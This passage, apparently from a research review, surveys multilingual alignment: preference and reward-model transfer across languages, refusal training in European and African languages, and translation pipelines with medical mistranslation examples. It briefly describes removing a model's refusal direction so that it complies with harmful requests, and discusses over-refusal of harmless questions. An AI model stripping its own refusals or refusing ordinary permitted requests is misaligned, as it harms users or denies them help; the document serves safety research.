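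The 18 languages were "unseen" only in preference training. Aya had already learned all of them in pretraining and fine-tuning. The full set of 23 languages does not include Swahili, Yoruba, Bengali or Khmer. The study shows that preference training transfers between languages a model has already learned, but it gives little evidence about languages the model has learned poorly.

### Reward models trained in English

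If preferences transfer across languages, a developer might not need multilingual preference data to train the reward model. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* tested this with about 86,000 English preference pairs and machine translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The researchers trained one reward model on the English pairs and one on each translation, and repeated this for two multilingual base models with 3 billion parameters each. They then measured how well each reward model picked the better answer in the four non-English languages.

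The English reward models had higher average accuracy in every case, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Their advantage was largest on reasoning questions, where it reached 26.7 points in Chinese. But in the easier of two chat categories, the reward models trained on Chinese translations beat the English ones by 14.0 and 11.1 points. Ordinary chat is closer than reasoning to what most people mean by helpfulness, so the overall average isn't a reliable guide for a developer working on Chinese.

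The researchers also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained Qwen on the pair. With the English reward model, Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English reward model gave better results than the translated ones in three languages and about the same results in Chinese.

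These findings are compatible with the conclusion of Dang and colleagues that multilingual preference data are necessary, because the chat model can train on prompts in many languages while a reward model trained in English scores its answers. The English reward models were compared only with models trained on machine-translated copies of the same data. Their success is a good reason not to translate 86,000 pairs, but it doesn't show that they would beat a reward model trained on the judgments of Korean speakers.

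All four languages are high- or mid-resource. A reward model trained in English can rank Igbo answers only if the model it is built on can read Igbo. In *The Language Barrier*, a reward model did no better than chance in low-resource languages, even after training on translated preference pairs. Before using an English reward model for Igbo, a developer could test it on a few hundred pairs of answers that Igbo speakers have ranked.

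### Rewards from the model itself

Implicit cross-lingual rewarding, a method from 2025, does without a separate reward model. It uses the implicit reward from the DPO formula, which anyone can calculate by comparing a model after DPO with the same model before it. The developers of the method started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through DPO in English, and then repeated the following steps twice:

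1. The model writes ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language, which Google Translate has translated from English.
2. Software pairs each answer with the English original of its prompt, plus an instruction to answer in the language in question, and calculates the implicit reward. It subtracts a penalty for length.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs, with the extra term that rewards the better answer directly.

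Using the English prompt makes sense because the model learned its preferences from English prompts. With the English prompt, the rewards matched GPT-4o's choices for 61% to 69% of pairs in Spanish, Russian, German and French, compared with 54% to 57% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer.

The method also improved results in three languages that have less text. The win rates in the table are against GPT-4 Turbo, so even a good result for a small model is well below 50%.

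| | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.4% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| After two rounds | 32.1% | 29.6% | 14.1% | 6.3% |

Thai and Bengali gained a lot. The win rates for Swahili and English both nearly doubled, so the gap between them grew from 14 to 26 points, though their ratio stayed the same. A developer who looked only at the Swahili results would see a success and miss that the gap with English had not narrowed.

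Longer answers may account for part of these gains. In the experiments with European languages, the model's answers became about a third longer, and the average gain shrank from 12.7 points to 6.0 after an adjustment for length. The results for Thai, Bengali and Swahili weren't adjusted for length. The comparison with GPT-4o's choices also covered only the European languages, so it doesn't show how accurate the rewards are in Swahili.

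### When DPO makes Swahili worse

Lee and colleagues found that preference training can make a model worse in a low-resource language. They had GPT-5 translate 3,000 English preference pairs, including both answers, into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and used most of them to train three small models. Ordinary DPO on the English and translated pairs together improved the models in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean but made them worse in Swahili and Bengali.

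They also tried their own method, which ranks four answers to each prompt instead of two. It puts the better answer in the target language first, then the better English answer, the worse answer in the target language and the worse English answer. The model is supposed to learn from the English pair which content is better while still learning to reply in the user's language. The table shows each model's win rate against its version from before preference training, so a rate below 50% means the judge thought training made the answers worse.

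| Model | Method | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 66.0% | 47.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Four-way ranking | 68.8% | 62.2% | 55.7% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 52.9% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Four-way ranking | 63.7% | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 55.4% | 38.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Four-way ranking | 64.0% | 43.7% | 36.8% |

The four-way ranking beat DPO everywhere, but Llama 3 was the only model it clearly improved in Swahili and Bengali. Llama 2 scored about 25% on a four-option exam in Swahili after every kind of training, the same as guessing. Such a model probably needs to train on more Swahili text before preference pairs can help.

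It is less clear why DPO hurt Llama 3 in Swahili and Bengali, since implicit cross-lingual rewarding used a form of DPO and helped a version of the same model. The successful method trained the model on its own answers, while Lee and colleagues used translations of other models' answers, which may have been too different from anything Llama would write in Swahili. The successful method also rewarded the better answer directly. Nobody has tested these explanations separately in the two studies.

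GPT-5's grades are somewhat uncertain because it also translated the training data and may favour wording like its own. A separate reward model scored Llama 3's Swahili answers slightly higher after DPO than before (−0.21 against −0.49), while GPT-5 slightly preferred the earlier ones. Both graders rated the four-way ranking well ahead in Swahili, and both found that DPO made Mistral worse. The larger effects are therefore more believable than the small ones, though ratings of 100 answers by a few Swahili speakers would be better evidence than either grader's scores.

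### Preferences from native speakers

Since 2025, several organisations have published preferences from people who speak the languages they judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, includes 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages. The prompts come from real ChatGPT conversations, and annotators had to be fluent in the language. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the comparisons, while Indonesian has the smallest share at 2.1%, or about 170. None of the 13 is a low-resource language.

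Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Before collecting them, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in these countries and found that the answers people can choose from limit what a developer can learn about their preferences. For example, if someone writes that he is struggling with a loss, some people would like a reply that mentions faith and others a secular one, but ordinary sampling rarely offers both. When 21 models each wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with different values raised this to 60%.

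A developer could therefore pay Hindi speakers to compare answers and still learn little about what they want, because the answers all reflect the outlook of the models that wrote them. Using more models won't solve this. In the study, one model with the new instruction gave more useful comparisons than 21 models without it.

The French government collects preferences from volunteers through its website compar:IA, where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, count over 250,000 votes by February 2026, with 89% of the prompts in French. The data contain questions that French speakers chose to ask, unlike a translated collection. Many come from schools and universities, so the votes reflect students' needs more than the general public's. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that a July 2026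 release had 137,293 votes in French with a clear winner.

Not all of this can be used for training, because the licences of commercial models and some open ones allow others to use their answers only for analysis and evaluation. The approach also depends on many volunteers. The site had more than 300,000 visitors in 16 months. It is expanding to other languages, starting with Danish, which had supplied 1,240 prompts by February. A language with few speakers online would probably need paid annotators.

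### What native preferences cost

Collecting preferences mainly requires people's time. Nvidia had three to five annotators judge every comparison and write a short explanation in English. It kept the three judgments that agreed most for each comparison, which left over 24,000 in the multilingual part of its dataset. If each judgment took five minutes, they took about 2,000 hours in total, for a dataset that is small by English standards. Requiring explanations in English also excludes anyone who speaks only Korean or Indonesian, and for a language like Hausa it would exclude many of the people who most need a model that works in their language.

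Synthetic data also costs money. Some of the training runs by Dang and colleagues took five days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and running the models that write and rank the answers takes computing power too. But once the software exists, adding a language costs little, whereas collecting human preferences requires a separate group of annotators for each language.

It is hard to say whether native preferences are worth the extra money, because the available comparisons change several things at once. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their multilingual comparisons and another on their English ones, and used each to train Llama 3.3 70B. On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult questions, Llama's score rose from 62.4 to 69.8 with the multilingual reward model and to 87.0 with the English one. The test was in English, so it can't show which reward model would have produced better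 Korean. When the worse of two answers was longer, the multilingual reward model's accuracy fell by only 6.4 points, compared with 24.8 for the English one. A developer using an English reward model should therefore check that the chat model isn't just learning to write longer answers.

Evidence from pretraining is slightly more direct. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compared models trained on original Norwegian text with models trained on text translated into Norwegian. Throughout training, the models trained on original text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, while translated text seemed to add useful general knowledge. Preference data may follow the same pattern, but the original and translated texts also came from different sources, and Norwegian has far more text than Hausa. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*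 (2026) compares human-corrected with machine-translated preference pairs in Hausa, but for refusals rather than helpfulness.

A developer could compare the effects of translated and native preference data on helpfulness in Swahili by training two copies of a model on the same number of pairs. One copy would train on English pairs translated into Swahili with their original rankings, and the other on prompts and answers that Swahili speakers wrote and ranked. Other Swahili speakers would then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model produced which. A third copy, trained on the translated pairs with new rankings by Swahili speakers, would show whether any benefit came from the rankings or from the text.

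A cheaper way to use native speakers is to have them correct translations. *CAPO* (2025) treats the corrected version as the better answer and the raw machine translation as the worse one, and *Tower+* (2025) uses professional linguists' corrections in the same way to improve a model's translations. *CAPO* covers eight fairly well-resourced languages, with 100 examples each, but a developer could do the same in Yoruba. Each correction would produce a natural Yoruba answer and a preference pair. Because both versions have the same content, the pair would also teach the model to avoid translationese without the confound in Dang and colleagues' data, where the translated answer usually came from a weaker model. The pairs would not teach the model what Yoruba speakers want to know, since the content would still come from English.

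## Training refusals in many languages

Preference pairs can also teach a model when to refuse. In a refusal pair, the prompt is a harmful request, the better answer refuses in the user's language, and the worse answer complies. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the request and the refusal.

If the refusal is the better answer in every pair, a model can lower its DPO loss without getting better at recognising harm. Developers therefore also need pairs in which the refusal is the worse answer, preferably on the same topics.

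| Request in Swahili | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with poisoning someone | A refusal | An answer that helps |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | A clear warning | A refusal |

Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones in Swahili, and training on harmful requests alone raises these rates to 90% and 60%. The model now refuses many more harmful requests, but its refusal selectivity, the gap between the two rates, has dropped from 38 points to 30.

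### English-only and multilingual training in Europe

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether developers have to train refusals in every language. They built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages that pairs a refusal with a worse answer to the same question. Two models wrote harmful questions directly in each language, in 14 categories of harm, and the researchers kept those that two safety classifiers both labelled unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a copy with its refusal direction removed, so that it no longer refused, wrote the worse answers. The dataset has over 4,000 pairs per language, all with harmful requests.

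A researcher checked machine translations of 100 pairs per language, each with a better and a worse answer. All of the better answers were refusals, but the share of worse answers that the researcher found dangerous ranged from 96% in Polish to 57% in German. The model may therefore have learned from many German pairs to prefer a refusal to a harmless reply.

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction had also been removed. They trained the models with DPO on 2,889 pairs per language, using four selections of languages. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful replies to 1,400 new requests per language from the same 14 categories. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the other group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

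| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, other six | 70B, high-resource | 70B, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English-only training was not enough for the larger model, even though the test covered the same categories of harm. The model gave harmful replies to 0.05% of requests in English but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Meta's ordinary version of the model stayed below 10% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages reduced the rates to 0.7% in Slovak and 1.5% in Slovenian.

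The smaller model doesn't fit this conclusion. In the six less-resourced languages, it did better after English-only training than after training in all 12. Krasnodębska and colleagues' results show the balanced mixture of 12 languages working best only for the larger model, although they write that it worked best for both. On RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic output, the smaller model gave the fewest harmful replies after English-only training (1.0%) and the most after training in all 12 languages (2.2%).

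The mixture of 12 languages also contained 12 times as many pairs as the English set, so the larger model may have benefited from the extra pairs as well as the extra languages. A further experiment removed this difference by training the smaller model on 2,889 pairs in one language at a time. Averaged over all 12 test languages, English pairs led to the fewest harmful replies (2.5%) and Latvian pairs to the most (20.8%). In seven of the other 11 languages, including Latvian, English pairs worked better than pairs in the language itself. Training carried over better between related languages. After training on Czech pairs, the model gave harmful replies to 3.9% of requests in Polish and 6.1% in Slovak, but 18.8% in Latvian.

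### Side effects of the training

A refusal in English prevents harm, but a Slovak user may not understand it. The larger model nearly always replied in the language of the request. The smaller one did so for about 91% of the harmful test requests before training and about 68% afterwards, whether it was trained on English alone or on all 12 languages. After English-only training, it replied in Slovak to only 23% of Slovak requests. Including a language in the training data didn't always prevent the switch to another language, since the model trained on all 12 replied in French to only 22% of French requests. These figures come from harmful requests, so the model may switch languages less often when answering ordinary questions.

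The training barely affected general knowledge. On Global-MMLU, the smaller model's average score was 52.4% before training and between 52.0% and 52.4% afterwards. The larger model scored 73.0% before and between 72.7% and 72.9% after. These averages cover Chinese, Korean and nine of the 12 languages, all but Slovak, Slovenian and Latvian.

The training did more harm to the models' answers to ordinary requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and used a language model to rate the answers from 1 to 5. After the larger model had trained on all 12 languages, its average rating for correctness in the six less-resourced languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31. In Latvian it fell from 4.04 to 2.58. Yet the rating for fluency rose from 4.01 to 4.46. Over-refusal could explain this pattern, since refusing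 an ordinary request in good Latvian would be fluent but not correct. But the researchers didn't count refusals of harmless requests, so other explanations are possible. Some of the ratings may also be copying errors, because in one run of the smaller model the fluency score equals the correctness score in each of the six high-resource languages.

The results are a poor guide to languages such as Yoruba or Khmer. All 12 languages in RefusEU are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. The study counts Polish and Czech as low-resource, but they are high-resource by their share of Common Crawl, and only Latvian is in the low tier. In *The Language Barrier*, fine-tuning on Kamba answers didn't make a model safer even in Kamba. The RefusEU models had also been through Meta's safety training before someone removed their refusal direction, so DPO may have restored refusals that were partly still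 there, which is easier than teaching them from scratch. English-only training failed even under these favourable conditions, which is a stronger finding than the success of multilingual training.

### Using the English margin as a target

The method in *MPO*, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, uses a model's behaviour in English to guide its training in other languages. For each pair, it calculates the reward gap, which measures how strongly the model favours the safe answer:

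gap = log π(safe answer | request) ÷ *n*_safe − log π(unsafe answer | request) ÷ *n*_unsafe

As in the DPO formula, π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Dividing by *n*, the number of tokens, matters because unsafe answers tend to be much longer than refusals. On 100 translated test examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The typical token in a safe English answer was therefore about 4.9 times as likely as one in an unsafe answer, while in Swahili the two were almost equally likely.

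Training then lowers

loss = (β × gap_language − gap_English)² + ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. β is a constant, usually 1 or 1.5. In the second term, *h* is the model's activations at the last token of the English request, and *h*₀ is the same activations before training. This term discourages changes to the model's behaviour in English.

If β is 1 and a request has a gap of 1.6 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, the first term is (1.6 − 0.1)², or 2.25. It falls to zero when the Swahili gap is also 1.6 and rises if the Swahili gap grows further. DPO, by contrast, always rewards a wider gap between the two answers.

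The researchers needed only 100 English examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the model's own refusals as the safe answers and translated everything into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili with Google Translate, making 700 pairs in all. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with MPO and several other methods, and tested them on MultiJail. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, counting irrelevant replies as failures. The average also covers Chinese and Arabic.

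| Training method | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 52% | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 31% | 32% | 39% | 22% |
| DPO | 6% | 16% | 23% | 37% | 15% |
| CPO | 23% | 29% | 67% | 67% | 44% |
| MPO | 2% | 5% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

DPO reduced failures in every language, but barely at all in Swahili, where MPO cut them by more than two thirds. Because irrelevant replies count as failures, some of this gain may come from Llama learning to write a recognisable refusal in Swahili. The gains were smaller for Gemma 2 9B, which failed to refuse 11% of requests before MPO and 7% afterwards.

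CPO, which combines a preference loss with imitation of the better answer, made Llama less safe on this test, but on AdvBench-X, another set of harmful requests, it reduced failures from 21% to 9%. The same 700 pairs can make a model more or less safe depending on the training method and the test, so developers shouldn't rely on a single set of harmful requests to measure safety.

Other experiments suggest that MPO works because of its English target. With the Swahili gap as the target instead, the average failure rate rose to 44.5%. Adding more pairs brought diminishing returns for MPO and eventually made the other methods worse. Without the second term of the loss, the model refused slightly more harmful requests, but its average score for ordinary conversation fell from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10.

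The full method largely preserved general ability. In the six languages other than English, Llama's average score fell from 45.4% to 44.7% on a knowledge exam and rose from 40.1% to 44.7% on mathematics problems. These tests would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused only some harmless requests, such as a parent's question about cleaning products. MPO also depends on the model being safe in English, so it would be a poor choice for a model like Grok, which was least safe in English in some tests.

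### Copied refusals that made models less safe

A developer can also copy refusals from a safer model, a form of distillation. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three smaller models to imitate OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of MultiJail requests. The training data was o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages. All three models gave more unsafe replies after the fine-tuning than before.

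| Model | Before | After copying all replies | After copying only simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across training runs with different random seeds, but the one for Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Updating all of Gemma's parameters instead of about 0.5% of them gave a similar result (19.8%), so training only a small share of them didn't cause the increase.

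The main suspected cause is the kind of reply the models copied. Another model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject while staying just within the limits of safety, such as careful answers about controversial history and responses to unsafe role-play. O1-mini can judge how far to go, but a small model that imitates its replies may learn only to engage with such requests. Fine-tuning also doesn't show the small model a worse answer for comparison, as a preference pair would.

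The last column of the table supports this explanation. Without the boundary replies, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. Gemma did not, so something else must also have harmed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation magnifies the teacher's rare failures and that narrow training makes a model forget some of what it knew. They consider forgetting the most important cause and cite the models' math scores, which fell by 5 to 8 points. But after the filtering, those scores stayed low even though all three models were safer than after the unfiltered training. Forgetting alone therefore can't explain the loss of safety.

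A model trained only on blunt refusals of harmful questions may start to refuse harmless questions about the same subjects. MultiJail can't detect this because it has no matching harmless requests. A better training dataset might keep the careful answers to harmless questions and remove only those to harmful ones.

Swahili was not among the training languages. Before fine-tuning, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were irrelevant or incoherent. Fine-tuning reduced this share by about ten percentage points, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. Some of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from Qwen becoming better at Swahili.

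In this study, only the filtered data made models more resistant to attacks than the originals, and only in two of the three models. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues is therefore too favourable when it describes the study as improving resistance, with unfiltered data as a caveat.

### Harms specific to a place

Translated English data cover the dangers that English-speaking writers thought of, and are unlikely to include a toxic product sold in northern Nigeria or an insult that only people in one region recognise. A model trained with MPO would miss the same dangers in other languages that it misses in English, because its English behaviour is the training target.

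In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and Ermis (2024) used harmful prompts that people had labelled as global or local. A global harm is dangerous almost anywhere, such as help with building a bomb, while a local one depends on a place's history, laws or social divisions. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that the collection covers eight languages and the experiments used supervised fine-tuning and DPO with varying proportions of safety examples. Aakanksha and colleagues trained on both kinds of harm in six languages and report that general performance hardly declined.

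People who know a place well are expensive to hire, so some researchers use models to write more examples. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) expanded sets of global and local seed questions covering 12 cultures, then trained models on preference pairs. The tests included one for excessive caution. But a model can't write convincing examples of a local insult it hasn't learned, so local people still need to supply the seeds and check the results.

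Unpaired feedback, which needs only single answers marked as good or bad, is another way to save money. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Lim and colleagues (2025) combined it with fine-tuning for Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, for which preference pairs are hard to collect. This reduced toxic output by 99%, but the reduction is useful only if the model still answers ordinary questions in Singlish.

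### Data needs and effects on harmless requests

*How I Aligned Your Model* measured refusals of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on safety examples generated from templates reduced Llama's refusals of these requests from 25.0% to zero in Amharic and from 20.8% to 1.1% in Bengali. In Basque, which was not used in training, they fell from 22.0% to 4.9%. These are large improvements if the model still refuses the harmful versions. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains a model through internal pathways that several languages share, and reports refusal rates on XSTest similar to those before this training.

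The table compares the methods, with the language that has the least text in each test.

| Method | Training data | Lowest-resource language tested | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on RefusEU | 2,889 pairs per language | Latvian | Refusals not counted; answers less correct in less-resourced languages |
| MPO | 100 English pairs and their translations | Swahili | General scores almost unchanged; effect on sensitive questions unclear |
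| Distillation from o1-mini | About 28,000 prompts and replies | Javanese | Refusals not counted; mathematics scores fell |
| Template-based training | Safety examples made from templates | Amharic | Far fewer refusals of harmless lookalikes |

More training data does not necessarily make a model safer. Training models to copy about 28,000 replies made them less safe, while MPO improved safety in Swahili with only 100 translated pairs per language. Because it needs so little translated data, MPO is a good first choice for a model that is already safe in English and understands some Swahili. The developer would still need to test the model on harmless requests, checked by a Swahili speaker, to find out whether it has become too cautious.

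## Translating requests at run time and filtering in many languages

Only someone who controls a model can retrain it, but a clinic or shop that rents a commercial model can still change what goes in and what comes out by translating requests into English or adding a safety classifier.

### Two ways to use translation

A round trip puts translation on both sides of the model:

1. Software translates the user's Yoruba request into English.
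2. The model answers in English.
3. Software translates the answer into Yoruba.

Translating the request into English and the answer back lets the user benefit from the model's English knowledge and safety training, and an English classifier can check both the request and the answer. But a mistake in translating the request makes the model answer a different question, and a mistake in translating the answer reaches the user because the checks happen before that step.

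Translated filtering leaves the conversation in Yoruba and translates only for the classifier:

1. Software translates the request into English, and an English classifier labels it.
2. If the label is "safe", the model answers the original request in Yoruba.
3. Software translates the answer into English for the classifier, and the service either shows the user the original Yoruba answer or blocks it.

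With translated filtering, a bad translation can't make the answer worse, but it can cause the classifier to miss harmful content or flag a harmless question. The method doesn't improve the answers either, so it suits a model that writes good Yoruba but has weak safeguards.

### The break-even point

Let *e* be the share of questions the model answers correctly in English, *d* the share it answers correctly in the user's language, and *t* the share of texts that keep their meaning in one translation. A round trip succeeds only if both translations and the answer are right:

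share correct = *t* × *e* × *t* = *t*²*e*

The table uses invented numbers, with *e* at 90% and *d* at 75%.

| Meaning kept in each translation | Correct after a round trip | Correct when answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 75% |
| 91% | 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 65% | 75% |

The break-even point is *t* = √(*d*/*e*), or about 91% here. If the model answered only 45% of questions correctly in the user's language, the break-even point would drop to 71%. Mediocre translation can therefore improve answers in a language the model handles poorly but worsen them in one it handles well.

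The formula assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, which they probably aren't. For example, the translator may fail in both directions on a question full of medical terms. With a *t* of 85%, the share of correct answers would be 76.5% instead of 65% if the two translations always failed on the same questions, slightly better than answering directly, and 63% if they never did. The formula also treats every error as equally bad and ignores the chance that a model guesses the meaning of a garbled request. It is therefore useful only for a first estimate.

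### Translation against direct prompting

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared direct prompting with translation into English for ten languages, using DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from China. The table shows the share of correct answers on two of the paper's exams. MMLU-ProX has no Sinhala version.

| Language | Global-MMLU, direct | Global-MMLU, translated | MMLU-ProX, direct | MMLU-ProX, translated |
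|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% | – | – |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 43.4% | 64.5% |

Translation made almost no difference in Chinese but a very large one in Yoruba. On other tasks the effect was smaller. On questions about cause and effect, translation raised accuracy in Swahili from 87.4% to 91.8%. On finding an answer in a passage, it helped slightly in German (from 89.2% to 90.6%) and hurt slightly in Hindi (from 83.6% to 82.5%).

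The average gain on Global-MMLU, 9.3 points over the ten languages, is misleading because about half of it comes from Korean, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 84.8%. Without Korean the average gain is 4.9 points. The low starting score in Korean more likely came from a problem with the prompt, or with how the software read the answers, than from a shortage of Korean in the training data, as Wu and colleagues suggest. In another of their comparisons, a different Korean prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 36.7% to 77.6%, and it is hard to believe that the model is worse at Korean than at Yoruba.

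These exams also favour translation in two ways. Their questions were first written in English, so translating them recovers something close to the original, which can't happen with a question a Yoruba speaker types. The answers are also single letters, which don't need translating back into Yoruba. The Chinese result suggests the model would get at least 86% or so in English, which means translation out of Yoruba preserved about 72% of that score. If a second translation lost the same proportion, the 61.6% would fall to about 44%, only 5 points above direct prompting. This is a rough estimate because guessing inflates all of these figures, but it shows how much of the gain could disappear when a user needs an answer in Yoruba prose.

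Translation helped most on the tenth of questions with the lowest translation quality, raising accuracy by about 14 points, from 53.2% to 67.3%. The break-even formula explains this result, because these questions came mostly from low-resource languages, where direct answers were also poor. Translation quality still matters, since better translations led to more correct answers.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small program to choose between the direct and the translated answer for each question. It reached 82.3%, against 81.7% for always translating and 88.3% for a perfect chooser. Because it needs both answers, it roughly doubles the computation for a gain of 0.6 points over always translating. Asking the model to choose worked less well than always translating. For most services, deciding once per language whether to translate would take less computation and work nearly as well.

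Translation into English can greatly improve a model's accuracy and still leave it far below its accuracy in English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested whether models could judge claims when given the right evidence. Translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5%, compared with 80% on English claims. A Qwen model gained much less, from 34.2% to 42.6%. For Greek claims, translation raised Llama's accuracy from 24.7% to 64.2% and Qwen's from 46.8% to 51.1%. The study attributes part of the remaining gap to context that the translation lost or simplified.

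A developer can also translate only part of a prompt, for example by keeping the instructions in English and leaving the user's words untranslated. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) tested such mixtures in Hindi and French. Models that depend less on English have less to gain from an English prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model lost accuracy whenever any part was in Hindi or French, while BLOOMZ models, which are multilingual by design, improved with most of the mixtures.

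### Culture, tone and local facts

General exams can't show what users lose when their requests are translated into English and the answers are translated back. Wu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which direct prompting did better on questions about local culture, but they lacked suitable data to test this themselves. Schlaepfer warns that working through English also biases answers towards the norms of English speakers.

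Translating a request into English loses some information because the languages differ. Yoruba speakers use one word for "you" with a friend and another with an elder, while English uses the same word for both. After translation, the software has to guess how to address the user and may sound rude. Translation also removes a clue about where the user lives. A model that reads a question about school fees in Yoruba can infer that the user is probably Nigerian, but the same question in English could come from anywhere. The service can restore this clue by telling the model the user's language and country. Restoring a proverb, a joke or the name of a local dish is much harder once the translator has replaced it with a rough English equivalent.

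### Antibiotics translated as insecticide

The most serious errors can arise when a good answer is translated back into the user's language. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate's translations of English medical sentences into Amharic and Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The study used 500 sentences per language, half from World Health Organization health information and half from a Boston hospital's discharge instructions. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical harm it could cause, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their labels.

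In Tigrinya, the software consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide". One patient's instructions therefore said that she had received insecticide through a drip and should go home with more to take by mouth. "Smallpox" became "syphilis", "gonorrhea" became "diabetes" and "fever" became "coughing".

One Amharic translation left out the name of the drug amoxicillin but kept the dose. Another dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", which reversed the instruction. In others, advice to "wean down" a medication became advice to cut off breasts, and a warning about gaining 5 pounds became one about 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

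Across the two languages, 46.6% of the hospital translations and 38.5% of the health information failed to convey the meaning adequately. To find varied errors, Nigatu and colleagues selected sentences partly by how much they changed when translated into the other language and back, and partly by how many medical terms they contained. The results show that Google Translate makes such mistakes and that some of them recur whatever the sentence, but because of how the sentences were selected, the rates don't measure how often the mistakes happen in everyday use.

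The Tigrinya examples have since become widely known. The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes them from an article in Rest of World, and Digital Trends presents them in a discussion of chatbots that misunderstand their users. Neither names the study, but the examples match those of Nigatu and colleagues, who tested translation software rather than a chatbot. A better chatbot would not prevent these errors if the same software still translated its answers.

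Two changes helped only a little. Having a language model rephrase the English first reduced high-risk errors in the Amharic hospital translations by 3.6 percentage points, and translating through Arabic reduced them by 6.8 points in Tigrinya. Rephrasing corrected the error with pounds but also added facts, turning a patient's "stump" into the remaining part of a hand, though the original didn't say which limb. Neither change stopped "antibiotics" from being translated as "insecticide". Nigatu and colleagues suggest collecting correct translations of medical terms and adding them to the software's training data. A service could also keep a list of such terms and hold back any answer that contains one until a speaker of the language has checked it.

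Translation into English can also distort a patient's question. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that Gemini, translating from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, turned a phrase about a patient's history of diabetes into a question about a name given "in the sugar". This translation would give a model no indication that the patient had diabetes.

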